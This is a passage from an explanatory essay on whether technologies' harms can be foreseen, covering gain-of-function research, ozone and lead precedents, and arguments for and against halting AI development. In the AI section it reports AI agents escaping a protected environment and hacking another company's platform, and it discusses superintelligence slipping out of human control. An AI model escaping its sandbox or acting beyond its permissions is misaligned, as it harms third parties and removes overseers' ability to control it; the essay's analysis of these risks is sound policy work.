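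The spectrum suits such a mixed category, and it would have kept a tuberculosis project from being treated like work on a new pandemic flu. But in practice a funder must eventually approve or reject a project, and researchers who want the money can argue that a high score for importance makes up for a low one for safety, while the old condition that no safer method exists is harder to argue around.

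Supporters of gain-of-function research have difficulty answering Selgelid's point about fairness. A pandemic caused by an experiment would reach people everywhere, including those who had no say in the research and could not get a vaccine. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, expects the benefits to go mostly to wealthier people and countries. As with leaded petrol, the risk could have been unfair to impose even if the total benefits outweighed the harms.

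### Where the COVID-19 inquiry stands

No official investigation has established how the pandemic began. The World Health Organization's scientific advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had passed to people from bats, either directly or through another species. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident. China had not given it the genetic data from early patients that it had requested, or enough information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the safety of the city's laboratories.

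American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought a natural origin more likely, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a laboratory accident, with low confidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, partly on the grounds that Wuhan has China's leading laboratory for SARS-like viruses. Carlson (2026) reports in *Animal spillover?* that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries has revived the dispute.

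A leak would not necessarily implicate gain-of-function research. A worker could have caught a natural virus while collecting or storing it. In 2023, almost all the American intelligence agencies, including agencies that suspected a laboratory leak, said that SARS-CoV-2 had probably not been genetically engineered.

| How the pandemic began | What it would show about gain-of-function research |
|---|---|
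| An animal infected people outside any laboratory | Nothing about how dangerous the research is, though the research had failed to prevent the kind of event it was meant to prepare for |
| A worker caught a natural virus during research | Accidents with pandemic viruses happen, so estimates of the accident risk should rise |
| An enhanced virus escaped | The research caused a catastrophe |

### How far the verdict depends on it

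The results view and the evidence view differ here. On the results view, the verdict on the whole field could depend on whether the research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which is unknown. COVID-19 has caused more than seven million reported deaths, a harm far greater than any benefit claimed for the research. If an enhanced virus was responsible, people should not have done the work. If not, the research has so far done little harm and taught scientists something, so the verdict might be mildly favourable. Until the origin is known, a supporter of the results view can give only the odds of each verdict. Even a 1% chance that the research was responsible would mean 70,000 expected deaths to weigh against its benefits.

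On the evidence view, what happened in Wuhan does not affect whether the decisions made before the pandemic were right. The American government paid for the ferret experiments without the review its advisers had recommended in 2007, and before anyone had seriously estimated the risk or compared the work with safer alternatives. Such a comparison would have cost almost nothing relative to the possible loss, so the funders were wrong to go ahead without one. The 2014 pause was right for the same reason. The researchers deserve milder criticism, because they had their institutions' approval and took precautions well beyond the usual standard.

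The origin still matters for future decisions. A confirmed escape would be strong evidence that the risk is nearer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. But proof of a natural origin would be only weak evidence that the research is safe. If laboratories had done 100 years of such work in total, with a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, there would still have been a 90% chance that they started none, so both sides would have predicted a clean record.

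A funding ban based on the claim that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory would lose its justification if the virus turned out to be natural. An argument based on the estimated risk of the research, and on safer work being able to provide the same benefits, does not depend on the virus's origin. This argument is sound for experiments that could create a pandemic virus, but much weaker for most of the 40 suspended projects.

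Governments may never be certain enough of a technology's results to judge it by them. Some scientists think the 1977 flu epidemic began with a laboratory accident. Fouchier points out that researchers were also testing live flu strains on people at the time, and nearly half a century later nobody knows how the epidemic began.

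## How often are harms foreseen? The record of warnings and forecasts

To estimate how often people foresee a technology's harms, researchers need records of more than four famously dangerous technologies. They also need records of technologies that turned out to be harmless, and forecasts written before the outcome was known. They have been assembling parts of this larger record since the 1970s.

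### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma that CFCs partly escaped. While a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its effects to justify changing it, and once the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 the car's design would have been easy to change, but Collingridge thought nobody could have foreseen its effects on air pollution or oil supplies. Now the harms are obvious, but changing cars means changing the many other things that depend on them.

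Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists some of his suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open and building systems from many small units instead of a few large ones.

He admitted that this usually costs more. Suppose one version of a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year, and another, which is easier to withdraw, brings 8. Both may also do harm worth 30 a year that nobody would notice for ten years. Withdrawing the first version would then take another 20 years, and withdrawing the second would take two. Over 30 years, the second version is the better choice only if the chance of harm is above about 15%.

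Croy objects that nobody can judge whether flexibility is worth its cost without some idea of how likely and how serious the harm is, which Collingridge says people cannot know at an early stage. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money spent on flexibility is wasted. Speed can also matter more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy advises making at least some of the options under development easy to correct, which requires less foresight than deciding to make all of them so.

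### Judging an old technology with old information

Technology assessment is the study of a new technology's wider effects before people adopt it. Congress set up an office to do it in 1972, and during that decade some American researchers tried to test whether the method could foresee such effects. Anderson (2025), in *Choosing Our Technological Futures*, explains how they applied it to a technology whose history they knew, using only information from its early years. They called this retrospective technology assessment. For example, they could ask whether an early study of nuclear electricity would have predicted the problem of storing the waste.

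The test is easier than the real task because researchers who know how things turned out also know which effects to look for, and experiments on hindsight suggest that they cannot fully set this knowledge aside.

*A Retrospective Technology Assessment* (1979), edited by Vary Coates and Bernard Finn, applied the method to the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866. The cable's promoters had correctly expected it to speed up news and trade, but they were much too hopeful about its political effects. When an earlier cable briefly worked in 1858, President Buchanan hoped it would be a bond of perpetual peace between Britain and the United States. American Scientist's *A Wire Across the Ocean* (2015) describes effects on business, politics and language.

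Joel Tarr, a historian at Carnegie Mellon University, organised a conference on such studies in 1976 and edited a collection from it. His research on American sewers shows how one improvement can lead to the next problem. Nineteenth-century cities piped in clean water without planning where it would go after use. Flush toilets then overwhelmed the cesspools, so the cities built sewers, which mostly emptied into rivers. Typhoid spread in downstream towns that drank the water. An assessor could easily have predicted the overflowing cesspools, since water piped into a house has to leave it. Predicting the typhoid was harder, because many engineers believed that running water purified itself.

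The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues collected early forecasts about the telephone. The best came from people who understood both the engineering and the market. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell described a network of wires linking homes and businesses through a central exchange. His forecast was partly a plan, because he was writing to investors in a company that meant to build the network. A year later William Preece, a senior British Post Office engineer, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys.

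The telephone's effects on cities were harder to predict. It made skyscrapers practical, because without it messengers would have filled the lifts, but it also let firms and families move to the suburbs. An assessor in 1880 could have argued for either effect, and would have missed the other by predicting only one.

Forecasts of which inventions will arrive have a mixed record too. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, because steady trends in cost and performance were already visible. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013)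 found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Neither result is strong evidence about forecasts of harm, since predicting that people will have a machine is a different task from predicting what it will do to them.

### Warnings that came too early to be heeded

The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to EU governments, has published two large collections of cases in which people ignored warnings. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), Harremoës, Gee and colleagues asked specialists to date the first credible warning about a hazard and trace what people did about it. The specialists were to judge by the "spirit of the times", not by modern hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

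The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. In many of the 14 cases that the European Environment Agency's chapter *Twelve late lessons* draws together, decades passed before anyone took effective action. The chapter finds that in most of the cases somebody had the relevant information but the decision-makers did not. It distinguishes this "institutional ignorance" from cases where nobody in society knew.

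Sometimes officials had not looked for evidence of harm. British scientists identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986. The government's early position relied on cows not passing the disease to their calves, but researchers did not begin to test this until 1989. They eventually found that cows did pass it on. Meanwhile, officials reassured the public by saying there was no evidence of danger.

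The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including leaded petrol, mercury and DDT. Its editors chose the cases with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health. They looked for authors who had already studied the hazard at length, so the authors were well informed but often had a position to defend. The agency acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which people had a warning and did not act.

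A collection of only harmful technologies cannot show how often warnings are right. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 new products are harmful, and that scientists warn against 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. That makes 40 correct warnings and 190 mistaken ones, so only 17% of the warnings are right. But a book about the 50 harmful products would describe warnings about 40 of them, and readers could easily conclude that scientists who raise an alarm are nearly always correct.

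Reviewers have questioned individual cases as well. Maynard, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, agrees that people should clearly have taken more notice of some warnings but finds other cases less clear. A commentary from Cambridge Network argues that some governments overreacted, for example by treating old ceiling coatings that contained very little asbestos as being as hazardous as loose fibres. Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, recommends the second volume but objects that it studies each hazard in a separate chapter. That objection is fair for lead, which reaches the same child from several sources.

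### The 88 alleged false alarms

The editors of the first volume invited industry to suggest cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second volume, covers such cases. It draws on an earlier study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Krayer von Krauss had contributed to the first volume as an author and Tickner as a reviewer.

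They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later became at least 67% confident that the risk did not exist.

| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
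| Officials never regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their study does show that the critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, because they included the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

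It is much weaker evidence of how often regulators are wrong, because most of the 88 cases came from a handful of critics' publications rather than from a sample of regulations. The result also depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of them proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks.

Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues set too loose a standard for calling a risk real. They sometimes treated cautious official assumptions as measurements, or uncertain statistical links as proven causes. But a case had to meet a demanding test to count as a false alarm. Few did, partly because it is hard to show that something is safe. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had placed only one substance in its class for things that probably do not cause cancer.

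Three of the four genuine false alarms also did not involve refusing a technology. In 1976 the American government feared a flu pandemic and vaccinated 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, which they suspected the vaccine had caused. In 1971 officials mistakenly expected a crop disease to return and arranged for more maize to be planted. The sweetener saccharin was wrongly given a warning label but stayed on sale. The fourth case concerns food irradiation, which a government did hold back.

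### What refusals cost

People harmed by a technology can sometimes prove it, and they can sue or campaign. When someone dies because a useful product never went on sale, usually nobody knows that it could have existed. Critics of caution therefore have few victims to point to, even if caution has done a great deal of harm.

Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe. American officials estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, and that the benefits would be more than twice the costs.

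Hansen and Tickner doubt that the delay in approving food irradiation was entirely a loss, because cleaner farms and factories could also have prevented the illnesses. Their argument holds only for consumers who got cleaner food, and they concede that nobody knows whether reluctance to irradiate led to better hygiene. Many shoppers also refused to buy irradiated food, so earlier approval might have changed little.

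Golden Rice is a more prominent example. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice they had genetically modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that opposition to the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade.

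The estimate assumes that the rice was ready from about 2000. The version announced then contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with much more came only in 2005. Breeders still had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover blame the delay mainly on this breeding work. The institute breeding the rice reported in 2014 that its leading version yielded less than local varieties. Supporters answer that strict rules for genetically modified crops slowed the breeding too.

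The size of the benefit is also uncertain. An earlier study by Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated it at 0.2 to 1.4 million years of healthy life a year for India, depending largely on how widely people ate the rice and how much vitamin A they got from it. Other remedies reduce the benefit the rice could add. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice. The Philippine government approved the rice in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Opposition has probably cost some lives, but the figure of 1.4 million life-years assumes that opposition caused the whole delay.

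Some apparent refusals of a technology have causes other than fear. The risk analyst John Graham blamed the halt in building American nuclear power stations on excessive caution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But Hansen and Tickner point out that electricity companies had already delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors by September 1974, mainly because building costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected.

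### Direct, indirect and systemic effects

People have been best at foreseeing direct harm, meaning harm to those who make or handle something. Such people fall ill soon enough for a doctor or factory inspector to notice, as happened to people who worked with radiation or asbestos or who made leaded fuel. The usual failure in these cases was not acting on the warning.

Indirect harm appears much later or in a different place. People seldom predicted its exact form, but they sometimes had another good reason to stop. Nobody knew until about 1959 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that can take decades to appear. But if a government had controlled the dust in 1898 because it damaged lungs, it would have prevented much of the cancer too. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages, and in 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer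 in their daughters. Nobody had foreseen this, but a trial had shown in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriages. If doctors had stopped prescribing it then, fewer daughters would have developed the cancer.

The European Environment Agency lists six hazards, including benzene and sulphur dioxide, whose immediate effects people noticed before the slower ones, sometimes by decades. Other hazards, such as CFCs and BSE, lacked this early sign of harm.

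A better clue to some indirect harms is how long a substance lasts. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs and the industrial chemicals called PCBs were very stable, so they could have worked out that any problem would take years to go away. People can therefore sometimes tell how hard a mistake would be to correct without knowing what the mistake will be, which partly answers Croy's objection to Collingridge. A substance's stability is only a reason for more research or smaller releases, since many long-lasting substances, such as glass, are harmless.

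Systemic effects come from many people and firms changing what they do, and the record of foreseeing them is poor. The medieval historian Lynn White argued that the spinning wheel helped make printing worthwhile by making linen plentiful, which left more rags for papermakers and made paper cheaper. Nobody assessing the spinning wheel could have predicted printed books. In 1973 White questioned whether technology assessment was feasible.

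That conclusion is too strong for direct harms, but people mostly have to watch for systemic harms as they appear. The European Environment Agency therefore recommends long-term monitoring, but admits that it is hard to know what to monitor. The scientists who found the ozone hole were measuring the atmosphere for other reasons.

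## What this means for arguments about halting AI

Both sides in the dispute about halting AI cite earlier technologies as precedents. They disagree mainly about superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. Nobody has built it, so nobody can judge it by its results. A precedent helps only if AI resembles the earlier technology in the ways that mattered.

### The case for stopping

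On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing or releasing new AI models. They say the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their objection that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as "inevitable".

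The groups set out their evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Some of it is the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The complaint also cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a protected environment and hacked into another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered days later.

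A court in California cannot stop a laboratory in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty intended to halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide. The treaty would limit training, the process in which computers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building, and the coalition would restrict research into better training methods. People could go on using existing AI. The halt might last for decades,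 until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that regulators of nuclear power and other industries act against far smaller risks. But the 10% summarizes opinions, unlike an aircraft's accident rate. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure.

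### What waiting would cost

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could find cures for nearly all of these conditions. On this view, building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette.

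Bostrom's simplest calculation covers only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. An average also hides how the outcomes are spread. At a risk of 96% people could expect 56 years each, but only because of a 4% chance of living for 1,400.

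Bostrom does not recommend launching at such odds if waiting would help. When the model includes safety research, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. The paper is therefore a stronger argument against a long, early halt than against a short, late one.

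Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if AI killed everyone. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the question to later work. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of death in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and thinks that developers need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Parents could likewise have complained that they never consented to leaded petrol. But nobody has asked the old and the sick whether they consent to a delay, so requiring consent does not clearly favour either side.

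Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would also hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. President Trump has favoured rapid development to stay ahead of China, although Swenson notes that some heads of AI companies would like to slow down.

### "People ignored the warnings about lead"

Supporters of a halt can point out that scientists described the dangers of leaded petrol before it went on sale and that companies sold it anyway. The comparison holds if the warnings about AI are specific enough to check and the developers have not checked them.

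Some of the warnings meet the first condition. Engineers can test whether an agent breaks out of its protected environment, and agents have now done so outside the laboratory. These incidents resemble the poisonings at the tetraethyl lead factories, which were an early sign that the makers could not control their product. The warning about extinction is harder to check. Scher and colleagues expect trouble because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can look inside it and see what it will aim at. But no test on today's models can show whether a far more capable one would try to harm people. Early tests of leaded petrol might also have missed the harm to children.

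The companies differ from Ethyl in an important way, because the heads of AI companies announce the danger themselves, while Kettering and Howard told the public that its fears were groundless or unproven. The heads of AI companies could not later plead ignorance, which matters on the evidence view. Their knowledge of the danger does not show that they are wrong to continue, because people can reasonably think a known risk worth taking.

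The main failure after 1926 was that no independent researchers did the studies the committee had asked for. That precedent supports compulsory testing by people the developers do not pay. It supports a ban only if the test results are bad, or if the possible harm is too great to risk discovering it by experience.

Lead also had substitutes. The case for a halt would therefore be stronger if limited systems, such as ones that only design medicines, could bring most of the benefits Bostrom expects from superintelligence, but nobody has shown that they could.

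### "We can repair the damage, as we did with CFCs"

Opponents of a halt can cite the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments acted after scientists had found the damage. Repair was possible because the damage grew over decades, scientists outside the industry were measuring it, only a couple of dozen companies made the CFCs that caused it, and substitutes could be developed. CFCs also eventually break down by themselves, which helped.

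AI meets one of these conditions quite well. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so governments could control the supply, much as they controlled CFC production. It is doubtful that AI meets the others. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that ozone loss was slow and roughly steady, while AI is improving fast and accelerating. The thirteen years between Rowland and Molina's paper and the Montreal Protocol would be a very long time in AI.

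AI releases are also harder to undo. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once thousands of people have a copy, no government can collect them all, and unlike CFCs, the copies do not decay.

The CFC precedent is still useful for harms that build up gradually and visibly, such as job losses or widespread fake news. Governments could let the technology spread, measure the effects and correct them. The precedent is not reassuring about a model that people could not switch off. Even with CFCs, the repair depended on the industry's chance choice of chlorine instead of bromine.

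### "Somebody will build it anyway"

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that the bomb "truly was inevitable", because physicists in six countries saw the possibility soon after the discovery of fission. Barak thinks that any technical advance becomes cheaper with time, until it goes from impossible to inevitable. On this view, pauses in AI would make little difference in the long run. They might also lead several countries to reach the same level at once, which could be more or less dangerous.

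Barak also accepts that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later. Supporters of a halt might want just such a delay, if researchers used it to make AI safer. So the argument from inevitability works against a halt only if the delay would be very short or if nobody would learn much during it.

The length of the delay depends on who stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the same comparison with a mathematical model of a leading country and a follower. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under each policy. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI improves very rapidly.

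| Policy | Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed | Takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, at the best moment, and does safety research | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The percentages in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) depend on its model's assumption about how dangerous AI is, so they are not forecasts. They are more useful for ranking the policies, and a joint pause ranks best in both columns.

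Critics of a halt reply that each country would gain by cheating on it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Soon after thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper uses game theory to question whether a halt is against a country's interests.

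Whether a government would keep an agreement to halt work on superintelligence depends partly on how likely it thinks catastrophe is and what it expects its rival to do. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and thinks the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good. Breaking the agreement would then have an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the government does better to keep it. If it puts the chance at 5%, the expected value rises to 0.45 and it would be tempted to cheat. If it expects its rival to go ahead anyway, it faces the danger whatever it does, and may decide to race.

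The argument that somebody will build AI anyway is strong if governments think the risk is small or cannot check on one another. The Allies could not check on Germany in 1942, but large AI data centres are easier to find than a small group of physicists working with uranium.

### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

The atomic bomb is the most often cited precedent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm worldwide.

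Hatz also lists the differences that the authors and their critics point out:

- Nuclear weapons need physical material that inspectors can measure, while AI is software that people can copy.
- AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is one kind of weapon.
- Private companies lead AI development, but governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- AI is developing faster and less predictably.
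- Governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they agreed about the bomb after Hiroshima.

Barak adds that physicists could estimate a bomb's power with pen and paper before anyone had built one. Nobody can do this for the abilities of future AI, and forecasts of safety are as unreliable as forecasts of disaster.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because few authors want to copy nuclear rules directly. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence, and others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the studies concludes that the plan looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead. A halt that froze the present ranking of AI powers could fail for the same reason. Spies also carried secrets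 out of the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an AI developer could not count on a long secret lead to work on safety.

The comparison has also made radical proposals look less absurd, since governments did once discuss giving up national control of atomic energy. But Hatz included only works that draw recommendations from nuclear history, so the review cannot show how many researchers think the comparison is useless. The authors also warn that there has been only one nuclear age, so it cannot be compared with another.

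### "Past alarms were false"

People have warned about many technologies that turned out to be fairly safe, and opponents of a halt can argue that AI will be another. Researchers have no reliable figure for how often such warnings prove false. Even a good figure would only be a starting point, which people would need to adjust for the evidence about AI.

The argument works only if AI has already had a fair chance to do the predicted harm. This is true for some warnings, such as a prediction that a particular model would cause a disaster within a year of its release. If the year passed without one, the prediction was wrong. But the main warning concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and the safety of weaker models is little evidence that those would be safe. Similarly, a company could have sold a thousand gallons of leaded petrol without measurably harming any child, even though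 widespread use of the fuel harmed many.

A warning of a 10% risk can be correct even if nothing goes wrong, since nothing should go wrong nine times out of ten. The public may not see it that way. Bostrom lists this among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. If governments ignore the call and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warning, even if a later warning is better founded. A pause that comes too early could also backfire, by convincing people that pausing is pointless. Supporters of a halt therefore have their own reason to say what evidence would change their minds and to avoid predicting dates.

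### A disaster with nobody left to learn from it

People survived all four of the earlier technologies and could study their effects. Patterson measured the lead, Farman found the ozone hole, and historians read the companies' letters. If superintelligence killed everyone or took control for good, developing it would have been a terrible mistake on the results view, but nobody could hold an inquiry or use the lesson next time. People who wait for results before judging would therefore get an answer only if the technology turned out to be safe.

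Hindsight about smaller failures can still help engineers, who can study the agents that escaped in July 2026 and improve their defences, as pilots learn from near misses. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. A central question in the dispute is whether small failures resemble one that people could not recover from, and current evidence does not settle it.

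The obvious reply is that people can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost anything. If a tiny chance of extinction were enough to stop a technology, it would have stopped particle colliders, and perhaps radio. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* makes the related point that almost nobody would accept a devastating war now for the sake of huge calculated benefits in the distant future. It concludes that remote effects deserve little weight in decisions about AI as well.

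A rough calculation answers part of this objection because it doesn't depend on the distant future. Suppose that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths if it went well, as Bostrom hopes, and that a halt would remove all risk of it going badly. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, a halt would lead to that many deaths in about 13 years.

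| Risk of extinction that the halt removes | Longest halt that saves more lives than it costs |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About an hour |
| 1% | About 15 months |
| 10% | About 13 years |
| 23% | About 30 years |

So the argument from extinction does not justify stopping everything. A remote risk justifies almost no delay, but a risk as high as the companies' own leaders have suggested could justify years. By the table's figures, a halt lasting decades would be justified only if the risk is well above 10%, superintelligence would save far fewer lives than Bostrom thinks, or future generations count too.

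If we count future generations, almost any risk of extinction would outweigh the delay, and *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* has more force here. Extinction is unusual among remote effects because we can easily predict that no people will follow it. It is hard, however, to predict whether a particular halt would make extinction less likely over the following centuries. Bostrom notes that advanced AI might protect people from engineered diseases and other dangers, so those who oppose AI because it could cause disasters also have to count the disasters it might prevent.

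Arguments about halting AI depend heavily on where the probability of catastrophe comes from. Nobody has described a credible way for a collider to destroy the Earth, but many AI researchers, including some who build the systems, think loss of control is a serious possibility. Their estimates deserve some weight but are not measurements. Company heads may gain from making their products sound powerful, and firms that sell shares have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of.

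### Keeping a halt possible

Governments that cannot decide whether to stop AI can try to make sure that they will be able to stop it later. Barnett describes how they could lose this ability and rates how hard each loss would be to reverse. Some of the main ones are:

| What could happen | Why it would make a halt harder | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many hidden or small sites | Inspectors could not find enough of them | With difficulty |
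| Better methods cut the computing needed for training | Dangerous training would fall below any legal limit | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Nobody could prove that every copy had gone | Almost impossible |
| The economy comes to depend on ever better AI | Voters and investors would resist | With difficulty |
| States refuse foreign inspectors | Rivals would suspect cheating | Yes |

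The second row matters a great deal for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold. A model that now takes a hundred times the legal limit to train would fall below it in about four years at the lower rate and just over one year at the higher. This is why the treaty would restrict research as well as chips, though research is much harder to police.

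Barnett recommends steps that stop short of a halt. Governments would track advanced chips, stop the spread of the factories that make them, and fund research into monitoring their use. They would also require companies to report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with rivals. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would have built-in limits, suppliers would check their customers, and governments would license the largest users. These measures would make a halt technically possible before anybody ordered one.

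These proposals apply Collingridge's advice to policy by having governments accept a small burden now so that a mistake can still be corrected later. They suit people who disagree about the size of the risk, because a government can take the steps without deciding who is right. Barnett says that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning has the same flaw as the argument from unlikely disasters, since it would recommend acting early at any date and against any danger. It is acceptable here only because the first steps impose a fairly small burden.

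These measures carry risks. Barnett suggests selling small buyers fewer chips and renting them computing time instead, which would give a few large companies more control. Bostrom fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarian government. Tracking chips is far less extreme, but a system that could shut down any data centre would be tempting for a government to abuse.

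### Deciding when a halt should end

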